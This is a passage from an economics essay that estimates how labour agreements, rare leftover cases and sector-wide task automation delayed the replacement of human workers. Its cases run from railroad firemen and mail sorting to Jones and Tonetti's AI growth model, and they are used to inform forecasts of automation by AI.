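By the mid-1950s nearly all American trains were diesel, and railroads were losing business to other forms of transport. In 1956 the railroads asked for the right to decide when to use firemen, but they withdrew the proposal and agreed to wait three years before trying again in 1959. The union rejected the recommendations of two presidential boards, and by the summer of 1963 a national strike was imminent. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), management put the cost of firemen and other workers it considered unnecessary at $600 million a year. On 28 August, Congress imposed arbitration on a peacetime labour dispute for the first time.

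The arbitrators' decision, Award 282, let railroads eliminate 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. Firemen with more than ten years' service could keep their jobs until they retired or resigned. Those with two to ten years were entitled to a comparable job, and those with less received severance pay of up to six months' wages. Within about three years the railroads had removed 18,000 firemen and paid them $36 million in separation benefits, an average of $2,000 each.

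The award expired in 1966, and the union argued that the old rules then came back into force. Leventhal's court disagreed, but *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* (Corcoran, 1970) shows that the dispute was still before the courts four years later. The final settlement is best dated to 19 July 1972. An agreement with the United Transportation Union, which by then represented the firemen, required railroads to train firemen as locomotive engineers and set special seniority rules for those hired after that date.

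Contracts and disputes delayed the removal of most firemen by about 8 years, from the railroads' first request in 1956 until the award took effect in 1964. They delayed the final settlement by 16 years, counting from the same request. A diesel that entered service in 1937 could have carried an unnecessary fireman for 27 years. These estimates assume that the fireman did nothing else of value. The union disputed this on safety grounds, while the railroads replied that the head brakeman, who also rode in the cab, already gave the engineer any other help he needed. Nearly every railroad had signed the same agreement, so there is no comparable group of American railroads without it to measure the delay against.

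A smaller dispute in New York shows how a compromise can remove the reason to automate. In 1961 the city's transit authority planned to test a crewless subway train on the short 42nd Street line. The transport workers' union threatened to strike and won a promise that a driver would be aboard during the trial. Freeman reports that the authority found the savings disappointing and eventually abandoned the train. The trial could hardly have saved much labour with a driver still on the payroll. The same union had tacitly accepted the loss of nearly 8,000 jobs between 1955 and 1960, because the authority cut them by not replacing people who left.

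### Flight engineers

A flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) contains a detailed history of the job. In 1948, after a series of accidents, American regulators required a flight engineer on all airliners certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The regulators cited the size and complexity of aircraft such as the DC-6, which had entered service a year earlier with a cockpit designed for two. Airlines argued that the flight engineer's older duties, such as repairing aircraft at remote airfields, had disappeared from domestic routes. Pilots replied that heavier traffic and more complicated aircraft were tiring them.

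In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Airlines then flew the 737 with crews of different sizes, although the aircraft and the federal approval were the same, which makes the case close to a natural experiment.

| Airline | What happened on its 737s |
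|---|---|
| United | Arbitrators required three people from 1970 |
| Aloha | An arbitrator approved two in 1971, citing fair weather and light traffic |
| Frontier | Accepted three after the United ruling; returned to two in 1976 |
| Wien | An arbitrator required three in 1973; pilots went on strike over a change to two in 1977 and accepted it in 1979 |

United began flying the 737 with a crew of three in 1968 and, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, continued until 1981. Contracts kept a third person in the cockpit for about 6 years at Frontier and 9 at Wien, counting from the 1970 ruling, and for 13 years at United, counting from its first 737. Almost none of this delay was technical, since the aircraft was built for a crew of two. The third person may still have been useful at first. The United arbitrators expected two to be enough eventually but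 thought a third would improve safety while the aircraft was new.

The argument reached a crisis over larger aircraft. In 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots, and Boeing planned the same for its 757 and 767. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the government averted a walkout in March 1981 by agreeing to create a task force, which had 120 days to reach a conclusion. Its three members held ten days of public hearings and observed dozens of flights from on board.

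ALPA argued that a third person looking out would help avoid collisions and that two pilots could become overloaded when something went wrong. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the work so much that a third person might get bored and distract the others. The task force found that aircraft with two-person crews had safety records at least as good as those with three. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because two- and three-person crews flew different aircraft on different routes, but the task force also relied on workload tests. It concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, and potentially the 757 and 767. It also observed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

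Removing the second pilot would be a much bigger step than removing the flight engineer. If one of two pilots becomes incapacitated, the other can land the aircraft, but with no second pilot, a machine or someone on the ground would have to take over completely. ALPA also emphasises that pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency, though as a union it has an interest in keeping both jobs. There is also a legal barrier, since British legislation cited in *Single-pilot airline operations* requires at least two pilots on passenger aircraft weighing more than 5,700 kilograms. The move from two pilots to one therefore remains unfinished, although machines have done much of the cockpit work for decades.

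### Newspaper typesetters

Typesetters at New York's newspapers used Linotype machines, which cast lines of text in hot metal. Their union, a local branch of the International Typographical Union, had so much control over the composing rooms that it held what Freeman describes as a virtual veto over automation. In an extreme example from *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), union rules required printers to set advertisements again even when they arrived already set in type, and the printers then melted the new versions down.

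Publishers had looked for alternatives since at least the late 1940s. TIME's *Manhattan Project* describes how the New York Times, fearing a strike, hired 350 typists and other helpers and produced a trial edition without printers. This cost about $20,000 a week and was only an emergency measure. By the early 1960s publishers wanted to use punched tape, photographic typesetting and computers. Their disagreement with the printers contributed to a 114-day strike and lockout in 1962 and 1963. The settlement allowed some use of tape but prohibited layoffs because of it, and gave the printers a share of the savings.

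The Times first aimed to introduce computer typesetting in 1964, but in 1965 the newspapers gave up the right to introduce new forms of automation. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that when the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings, and the Post gave up the machine.

Bargaining power shifted to the publishers in 1974, when printers at the Daily News slowed their work and managers produced the paper without them. After an eighteen-day lockout, the union agreed an eleven-year contract with the News and the Times. It guaranteed lifetime jobs to all 1,800 regular and substitute printers and gave the newspapers an unlimited right to automate. Printers who retired received $2,500, and those who stayed received one six-month paid leave. Union members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

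In Freeman's account, the composing rooms were nearly deserted within a few years. The contract first postponed automation, then made it very fast because publishers no longer needed permission for each machine. The payroll shrank more slowly. If 4 percent of the printers had left each year, about 1,150 of the 1,800 would have remained when the contract ended, even if computers had been setting every page for most of that time.

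The delay lasted ten years, from 1964 to 1974, but the first computer systems may not have been good enough for a large daily paper. Some newspapers elsewhere had switched to early electronic typesetting by 1974, so the delay was probably at least five years. The census count of typesetters nationwide fell 16 percent, from about 193,000 in 1960 to 163,000 in 1970, but changes in the amount of printing also affected those figures.

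### How many years to add

| Case | Machine ready | Human role ended | Estimated added delay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operators in busy buildings | About 1950 | 61 percent gone by 1970 | 0 to 10 years | Cost of converting old buildings |
| Firemen on diesel trains | Nearly all trains diesel by the mid-1950s | 1964 to 1972 | 8 to 16 years | Value of the fireman's other work |
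| Flight engineers on the 737 | 1967 | 1976 to 1981 at three airlines | 6 to 13 years | Safety benefit of a third person at first |
| Typesetters at two New York papers | About 1964 | Within a few years of 1974 | 5 to 10 years | Quality of early computers |

These are judgements, not statistical ranges. The 737 estimate is the most reliable, because other airlines flew the same aircraft with two people in the cockpit, and the elevator estimate is the least reliable.

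A forecaster should not add ten years to every task based on this table. Historians remember these cases because people stayed, so the table can't be used to estimate how common such delays are. Freeman notes that the main telephone workers' union never opposed new technology, partly because the industry was growing fast enough to give displaced operators other work. If one task in five faces a ten-year delay of this kind and the rest face none, the average delay is two years.

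Few workers held the protected jobs, so the economic effect was probably small. In 1950, about 330,000 of 59 million American workers, or 0.6 percent, were elevator operators, locomotive firemen or typesetters, and many of them had no effective protection. The 1,800 New York printers were about 1 percent of the country's typesetters. Even the railroads' figure of $600 million a year, which management had a strong incentive to exaggerate, was only about 0.1 percent of American output in 1963.

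However, a small protected group can matter a great deal to a forecast of near-complete automation. Suppose machines are taking over an industry's tasks on a logistic curve with a 10–90 lag of 16 years, but rules reserve 5 percent of the tasks for people. The industry then reaches a 90 percent machine share about two and a half years later than it otherwise would, and it cannot reach 99 percent until the rules change. Many people's work can also depend on a few workers. In the 1945 strike, 15,000 people kept 1.5 million others from work.

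### A check for a new case

A forecaster can judge whether a task is likely to face this kind of delay by asking who must give permission, who is blamed for errors, and whether those who wait lose out to competitors.

The need for permission can by itself delay automation for a long time. New York printers held up computers for years because publishers needed their consent, even though typesetting errors rarely hurt anyone. It helps to ask what the people who can refuse would accept in exchange for agreeing. The printers wanted secure jobs, and once publishers offered them, nearly all the printers voted for automation. Regulators and frightened passengers cannot accept such a bargain. They need evidence of safety, which may take years of operation to collect.

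Blame matters most when errors are rare but disastrous. An airline that removes one pilot from the cockpit saves that pilot's pay on every flight, but a single crash could destroy public confidence in the airline. Current rules on AI in medicine and driving reflect similar concerns.

Competition pushes an employer to automate only if its rivals are free to do so. Trucks and barges put pressure on the railroads, but no railroad could easily get ahead of another by dropping firemen, because nearly all had signed the same agreement. New York publishers bargained together and faced the same union.

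Suppose a translation company wants to use AI for product manuals. It needs only its customers' consent, errors can usually be fixed with a correction, and a rival that uses AI can offer a lower price, so a forecaster has little reason to add any delay after the system is good enough. If a court wants to replace its interpreters with AI, the judge or the legislature may have to approve, a mistake could send an innocent person to prison, and defendants cannot take their cases to a faster court. For the court, a delay of around ten years would be a reasonable starting estimate, with a wide range on either side.

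## Delay from the last remaining tasks: weaving, bank counters and mail sorting

Even a machine that is cheap, fits the business and has been approved by everyone involved may fail at some of the work. For example, a sorting machine might read typed addresses but not smudged ones. People still handle the cases it can't, and automating those can take as long as automating all the rest.

### Why the last cases take so long

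Employers usually automate the easy cases first. The hard cases that remain tend to be rare and unlike one another, so solving one kind may help little with the next.

Suppose a machine must handle 10,000 kinds of case, each needing its own solution. The second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third most common a third as often, and so on. Engineers solve 500 kinds a year, starting with the most common.

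| Share of cases the machine handles | Kinds solved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 2 months |
| 90% | 3,760 | 7.5 years |
| 99% | 9,070 | 18 years |
| 100% | 10,000 | 20 years |

Going from 90 to 99 percent takes longer than reaching 90, even though the engineers never slow down.

In practice the firm might stop much earlier. If each solution costs $10,000 and a person can handle a case for $1, a solution pays for itself within five years only if it handles a kind of case that occurs at least 2,000 times a year. A firm with a million cases a year should therefore solve about 50 kinds and leave more than half its cases to people. A firm with 100 million should solve about 5,100 kinds, which cover 93 percent of its cases. Larger operations can thus profitably automate rarer kinds of cases. Similarly, AT&T converted its smallest telephone exchanges last.

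### How partial automation can add jobs

As long as people do part of the work, automating the rest can increase the number employed. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expresses this as

L = D(p) / A

where L is the hours of labour an industry uses, D(p) is the quantity customers buy at price p, and A is output per hour. In his model competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost of each unit, so doubling A halves the price. Employment then rises if sales more than double. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

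Suppose weavers earn $10 an hour and make one yard of cloth an hour, so a yard costs $10. Customers buy 1,000 yards a week. A new loom then halves the labour per yard.

| | Price per yard | Yards sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new loom | $10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After, elasticity 2.13 | $5 | 4,380 | 2,190 |
| After, elasticity 1 | $5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| After, elasticity 0.02 | $5 | 1,014 | 507 |

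The highest and lowest elasticities are Bessen's rough estimates for American cotton cloth in 1810 and 1995. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* reports that textile productivity grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so the drop in elasticity explains the eventual job losses better than faster automation does. Once a machine can run without workers, extra sales create no work for people.

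### Weaving

The British cotton industry lost nearly all its hand weavers while its total workforce grew. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reproduces employment estimates from 1910 and older counts of power looms.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Factory workers, spinning and weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | Almost none | 60,000 |
| 1801 | 164,000 | Almost none | 83,000 |
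| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | At least 100,000 | 208,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 |

The number of hand weavers kept rising until 1820 and stayed at about 240,000 until 1831. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap, and annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. But the weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Many stayed because Lancashire had little other work, so their numbers held steady while their living standards collapsed.

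Loom speeds give a rough estimate of the share of cloth made by machine. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that a good hand weaver passed the thread across the cloth 65 times a minute, allowing for stoppages. Power looms reached about the same speed by 1820, but factories ran them for longer hours, so each probably made at least one and a half times as much cloth as a hand weaver. That puts the machine share in 1820 at 8 or 9 percent. By 1833 power looms were faster, but hand weavers were working much longer days to make up for lower pay. If each power loom made as much cloth as one or two hand weavers, machines made between a third and a half of the cloth that year.

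This series has no loom count for 1850. If looms had multiplied as fast as factory workers since 1833, and each did the work of two hand weavers, the machine share was about 89 percent, which puts the 10–90 lag at roughly 30 years. The lag would be nearer 20 years if the historian David Landes was right that a power loom had an advantage of as much as 7.5 to 1 by the mid-1820s, but Allen's speeds make that ratio look too high for ordinary cloth.

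Power looms started with coarse cotton and moved to finer cloth as they improved, so hand weavers kept the more difficult fabrics longest. The looms' effective speed rose from 35 passes a minute in 1803 to about 100 in 1836 and 200 in 1860.

Wages mattered as well as difficulty, as they did for the tractor. The 1803 loom was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver, but Allen calculates that it could pay because hand weavers were so expensive. If hand weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, the loom would have needed a speed of about 64 to pay. In Ulster, where labour was cheap, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although power looms needed only minor changes to weave it. Mills began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had reduced the workforce and raised wages.

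*The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914* reports that power looms had almost completely replaced handlooms in the United States by 1860. The number of factory weavers nevertheless grew. Bessen (2015) reports that during the nineteenth century power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. In his later figures for cotton textiles as a whole, output per worker rose almost thirtyfold and cloth consumption rose a hundredfold. If American mills had made all the cloth, they would have needed more than three times as much labour.

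The remaining 2 percent of the work was spread across every loom, so the 98 percent is not a machine share in the usual sense. A weaver had to attend to each loom at least every eight minutes. With six looms, a common number in 1880, that meant an interruption at least every 80 seconds. Mills could not hand these interruptions to a few specialists elsewhere. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, attributes much of the labour saving to knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, rather than to better machinery.

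American textile employment peaked nearly a century before employment in car manufacturing did. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Productivity kept rising, but demand for cloth no longer grew enough to offset the labor saved. Imports also reduced employment, especially after the mid-1990s.

### Bank counters

American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. By 2015 there were more than 400,000. The machines took over much of the work of dispensing cash and accepting deposits. Bessen found that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

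These changes nearly cancel out. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so urban teller employment would have fallen by about 7 percent. But nationally, the number of tellers did not fall as cash machines spread. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial services and serving customers whose needs a machine couldn't meet, such as small businesses.

New branches could protect teller jobs only while customers still wanted to visit branches. After about 2010, customers increasingly banked online and by phone, banks closed branches, and teller employment fell. Online banking often removed the need for a visit that cash machines had only partly automated. A forecaster who looked only at how many of a teller's tasks a cash machine could do would have missed this change.

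### Mail sorting

American mail sorting provides the clearest record of machines taking over a perceptual task. When a sorting machine can't read an address, it sends an image to a remote encoding centre, where a person called a keyer works out the address. The United States Postal Service (USPS) opened the first of 55 centres in Salt Lake City in 1994. They employed about 32,000 keyers at one time, according to the letter carriers' union magazine, The Postal Record (2022).

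| Date | Addresses machines could read | Centres open | Images sent to keyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | 2% of handwritten addresses | Up to 55 | 19 billion in 1997 |
| Between 1999 and 2009 | More than 90% of mail | 12 | – |
| 2009 | 95% of mail | 5 | – |
| 2013 | Nearly 98% of handwritten and 99.5% of printed addresses | 2 | 2.4 billion a year |
| 2024 | About 99% of mail | 1 | About 840 million a year |

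The starting figure and the 2009 figure come from USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center*. The 2013 figures and the 1997 image count come from USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center*. Post & Parcel's *Postal Service plans to close center in Tampa* gives the undated figure of more than 90 percent, and USPS (2024) gives the latest share. Postal Times reports 2.3 million images a day at the last centre, or about 840 million a year.

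Some rows cover all mail and others only handwriting, so they do not form a single curve. For handwriting alone, machines went from 2 to 98 percent in about 19 years. A logistic curve through those two points rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 11 years.

Progress then seems to have almost stopped. In 2013 machines failed to read 0.5 percent of printed addresses and 2 percent of handwritten ones, so the unread share of all mail must have been between those figures. In 2024 it was about 1 percent. The number of images sent to keyers still fell by 65 percent over that period, probably mostly because people sent fewer letters, particularly handwritten ones. The 1 percent figure is uncertain, since Postal Times' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting* reports that Utah's sorting plant sends keyers about 75,000 of its 3 million pieces a day, or 2.5 percent.

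USPS intended the centres as a temporary fix until better technology made them unnecessary. The first one was still running around the clock, with more than 730 staff, thirty years after it opened. It had taken over some of the hardest work from centres that closed, including change-of-address mail. But the total number of keyers had fallen by about 98 percent. USPS could close nearly all the centres before it had automated every case because an unreadable address, unlike a loom that needs attention, can go to a worker anywhere in the country.

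### A model of a slow finish

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a theoretical reason why automation might slow down near the end. In their model, AI improves at a task by learning from data, and each unit of output produces more data about that task. The data never lose their value, but each addition helps less than the one before. A machine's productivity at task i is

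fᵢ × (data on task i)^η

where fᵢ measures how useful the data are for that task and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the benefit of more data diminishes. Workers' productivity is constant, and firms use whichever of machines or workers is cheaper for each task. The basic version holds the total amounts of labour and capital fixed and lets no task learn from another's data.

If tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, machines eventually do almost everything. The share of tasks left to people follows a power law, which means that it shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of time:

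human share ≈ C × (1 + t/τ)^(−η/(1−η))

Here C is the human share at the start, t is the time since then, and τ is the time it takes for new data to matter as much as the data available at the start. Late in the process, halving the human share takes as long as the time already elapsed if η = 0.5, and 15 times as long as the time already elapsed if η = 0.2. The automation rate therefore falls towards zero, whereas on a logistic curve it rises towards a constant. People keep the last tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines, even if machines can do them.

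Farboodi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation using η = 0.2, in which automation is fast at first and slows once machines do about 95 percent of tasks. The 95 percent figure depends on the values they chose, so it is not an estimate of where real automation will slow down.

The mail record is a rough test of the curve's shape, although it covers cases within one task and the model covers tasks across an economy. From the mid-1990s to 2013, the share of handwritten addresses that machines left unread fell by an average of about 19 percent a year. At that pace, the unread share of all mail would have fallen by about nine tenths between 2013 and 2024. That share hardly changed, which fits a falling automation rate better than the end of a logistic curve.

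The mail record supports a slow finish, but it fits a simple power law poorly, especially with the simulation's η of 0.2. Machines read 95 percent of mail about 15 years after the first centre opened. With η = 0.2, reaching 99 percent would take more than 9,000 years from the opening, but USPS did it within 30. Matching that requires an η of about 0.7, and even then the curve doesn't reproduce the rapid gains before 2013 and the near standstill afterwards. Some of the remaining addresses may be too incomplete for any machine to read, and USPS had less to gain from better readers as handwritten mail declined.

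The model gives different results under other assumptions. If tasks substitute easily for one another and differ enough in how useful their data are, production concentrates on the tasks machines already do well, and automation never becomes complete. If data from every task can help every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, automation always approaches completion. If firms can accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive, so the power law should not be applied to an economy that is rapidly building more computers.

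### A check for a new task

To judge how much the last cases will matter, a forecaster needs to know how common exceptions are, how much harm an error does, and whether a small team can handle the exceptions for everyone.

Suppose a company processes 100,000 invoices a month, which take clerks an average of 2 minutes each, or about 3,330 hours in total. An AI system handles 95 percent of the invoices, but the remaining 5,000 are difficult and take clerks 6 minutes each. That leaves 500 hours of work, or 15 percent of the original total. Counting invoices instead of hours would put the remaining human work at 5 percent, a third of its actual size.

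If clerks cost $30 an hour, the company saves about $85,000 a month before paying for the system. If the system also makes 200 mistakes a month that a clerk would have caught, and each costs $50, the total is $10,000 and the company should still automate. If each mistake costs $500, the total is $100,000, so the company should keep the clerks or find a cheap way to check the system's work.

If all the exceptions can go to one office, three or four clerks can deal with them, and the company can cut most of its staff long before the system handles every invoice. But if the company has 20 warehouses and someone has to inspect the goods where they were received, it may need a clerk at each one. It would then employ 20 people instead of 21, and wouldn't get most of the savings until the system could handle the exceptions too.

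## Rates for whole sectors since 1950 and the growth forecast built on them

Each case so far concerns one task or occupation. AI that could do all cognitive work would have to automate thousands of tasks, and the last ones it reached could hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the American economy since 1950, and use the result to forecast economic growth under AI. Their forecast is one of the main arguments for a slow transition, and it depends heavily on how they measured past automation.

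Most of the figures here come from the 29 March version of Jones and Tonetti (2026), which they marked as preliminary. They published a later version in November through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation.

### How they measured automation

Nobody kept a record of which tasks machines did in each American industry in each decade. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to compile one, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that searches for and reads sources before it answers.

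They first asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that people could do and that were essential to a sector both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, with answers such as 0, 35 or 100 percent. The machine share is the unweighted average of these percentages. For American private business, this share rose as follows:

| Year | Machine share | Left to people | Automation rate since previous date |
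|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 1.6% a year |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 1.9% a year |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 1.7% a year |

The machine share gained 22 points in the first 25 years and 9 in the last 23, but the automation rate stayed close to its average of 1.7 percent. On a logistic curve, that rate would have more than doubled as the share rose from 33 to 81 percent. The economy as a whole therefore looks more like the constant-rate curve, on which the last tenth takes a very long time.

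### What could bias the labels

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate of the automation rate the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to calculate standard errors, but the March figures have none.

Equal weighting makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the work. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, and machines do 33 of them in 1950 and 81 in 2023. If the model had split each of the 19 tasks still done by people into two, the list would have 119 tasks. The machine share would then go from 28 to 68 percent, and the automation rate would be 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.7, with no difference in the economy itself. Management is an obvious task to split, because the prompt for car manufacturing suggests "Management of the factory" as a single task, alongside tasks as narrow as attaching tyres.

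The list also leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task, as when a farmer tills the soil with a tractor instead of an ox. This fits ploughing better than computer repair. If ten new tasks had appeared by 2023 and people did all of them, the machine share would fall to 74 percent and the automation rate to about 1.3 percent. The prompt also tends to raise both estimates, because it tells the model not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised.

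Where sources are thin, a language model may fill the gap with a smooth trend, which would make the rate look steadier than it was. The published prompts are also not very polished. The one for car manufacturing includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that have automated the task, which was evidently left over from the agriculture prompt.

A study of job automation in *Economics Letters*, described in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, found only gradual change over two decades. This gives some outside support for the absence of a sudden break, but little evidence on whether the right rate is 1 percent or 2.

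### From rates to durations

At a constant automation rate x, the time a sector takes to go from machine share a to machine share b is

years = ln[(1 − a) / (1 − b)] / x

As automation rises from 20 to 90 percent, the human share falls from 80 to 10 percent, a factor of eight. If the human share shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, this takes ln 8 / 0.017, or about 122 years.

| Sector | Automation rate | Years from 20% to 90% | Years from 90% to 99% |
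|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 122 | 135 |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 130 | 144 |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 104 | 115 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 87 | 96 |
| Software and publishing | 3.2% | 65 | 72 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2% | 50 | 55 |

The rates for private business and agriculture start in 1950 and the others in 1987. The last row describes the making of computers, not the work that computers do. All the durations are partly extrapolated. In private business, the labels cover only the range from 33 to 81 percent, and the 122-year duration comes from extending the same rate back to about 1940 and forward to about 2061.

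A century is far longer than the 16 years machines took to go from picking 10 to 90 percent of American cotton, mainly because machines for different tasks arrive at different times. Suppose a sector has 100 tasks, each taking 16 years to go from 10 to 90 percent automated, and one task reaches its halfway point every year for a century. The sector would then take about 80 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. It would still take about 80 years if each task took only three, as the tomato harvest did.

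A sector may therefore automate slowly only because inventors took a long time to produce one machine after another, so its slowness is not evidence that employers are slow to adopt each machine. This matters for AI because a single system might learn many tasks at around the same time. If the 100 halfway points fell within ten years instead of a hundred, and each task still had a lag of 16 years, the sector would take about 18 years. Applying the 120-year figure to AI assumes that AI will reach tasks one by one, as earlier machines did.

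### Weak links

Slow progress on a weak link, a task that output cannot do without, limits everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993, which takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones and Tonetti's production function gives it a precise form:

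Y = [sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is that task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage elsewhere, but if it is below 1, no amount can. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

In an economy with two equally important tasks, if machines become ten times as productive at one and the other stays the same, total output rises by 34.3 percent. If they become infinitely productive at that task, output rises by 34.6 percent. After the tenfold improvement, further growth therefore depends almost entirely on progress in the other task.

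For infinitely productive machines there is a simple formula. If the tasks they take over account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply it to cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for tasks a remote worker with a computer could do, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, the multiplier is 1.5^0.43, a gain of about 19 percent. They report 18 percent.

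| Share of GDP taken over | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | × 1.005 | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| One third | × 1.11 | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| One half | × 1.19 | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 8 |
| 95% | × 2.1 | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The 18 percent is only a first effect. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people whose work the machines took over do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48 percent with the same elasticity, which is still far from an explosion.

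The table shows how much the forecast depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti argue for a value of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital substitutes for labour. A review of many such studies suggests an average of 0.3, while two recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms in those studies could also respond by automating more tasks, so the estimates should be higher than σ itself. This argument is sound for the modest changes in prices and wages that the studies observed, but nobody has measured how firms would rearrange production around a task that had become almost free.

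The second piece of evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, so computing's share of national income should have risen sharply if computing could easily replace other inputs. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The later fall is what weak links would produce, since the price of computing power fell faster than firms found uses for it.

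Later work appears to use a still lower elasticity. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which requires σ to be 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes Jones and Tonetti's results that making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68 percent on impact. The 68 percent loss also fits a σ of 0.2, since a σ of 0.3 would give a loss of 39 percent.

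### The test with the automation rate halved

Jones and Tonetti do not observe how fast machines improve at their tasks. They infer it from official productivity statistics and the automation rate, by dividing growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machine lead

Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. In private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement that affects every task. The machine lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

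Automation leaves the same workforce with fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti subtract this effect, which is the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, from the 2.3 percent annual growth in labour's effective productivity. That gives 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1. Capital's share averaged 0.35, so the machine lead must be at least about 3.6 points for the two parts to add up to 1.2. This figure is a minimum because they assume firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

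On these figures, machines account for essentially all of the growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

They then repeat the calculation assuming that the true automation rate is half what ChatGPT reported. The baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent, and the minimum machine lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, or from 3.8 to −1.0 in the software sector. Total growth is unchanged, but hardly any of it has to come from machines improving faster than people. A halving is plausible, since splitting 19 tasks in two cut the rate by a third.

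Changing the elasticity, σ, weakens the historical findings less than changing the labels does. With σ at 0.1, the machine lead is still at least 2.2 points, and stopping automation in 1950 would still have eliminated at least 57 percent of productivity growth.

### Two simulated futures

To make the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. New ideas raise the productivity of machines much more than that of people. A fixed share of output pays for research, so when automation raises output, research grows and yields ideas that automate further tasks. Weak links limit how much output rises each time this cycle repeats.

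The model behind the growth forecast is run at two speeds. One continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing.

| | Historical pattern | All machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine lead | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
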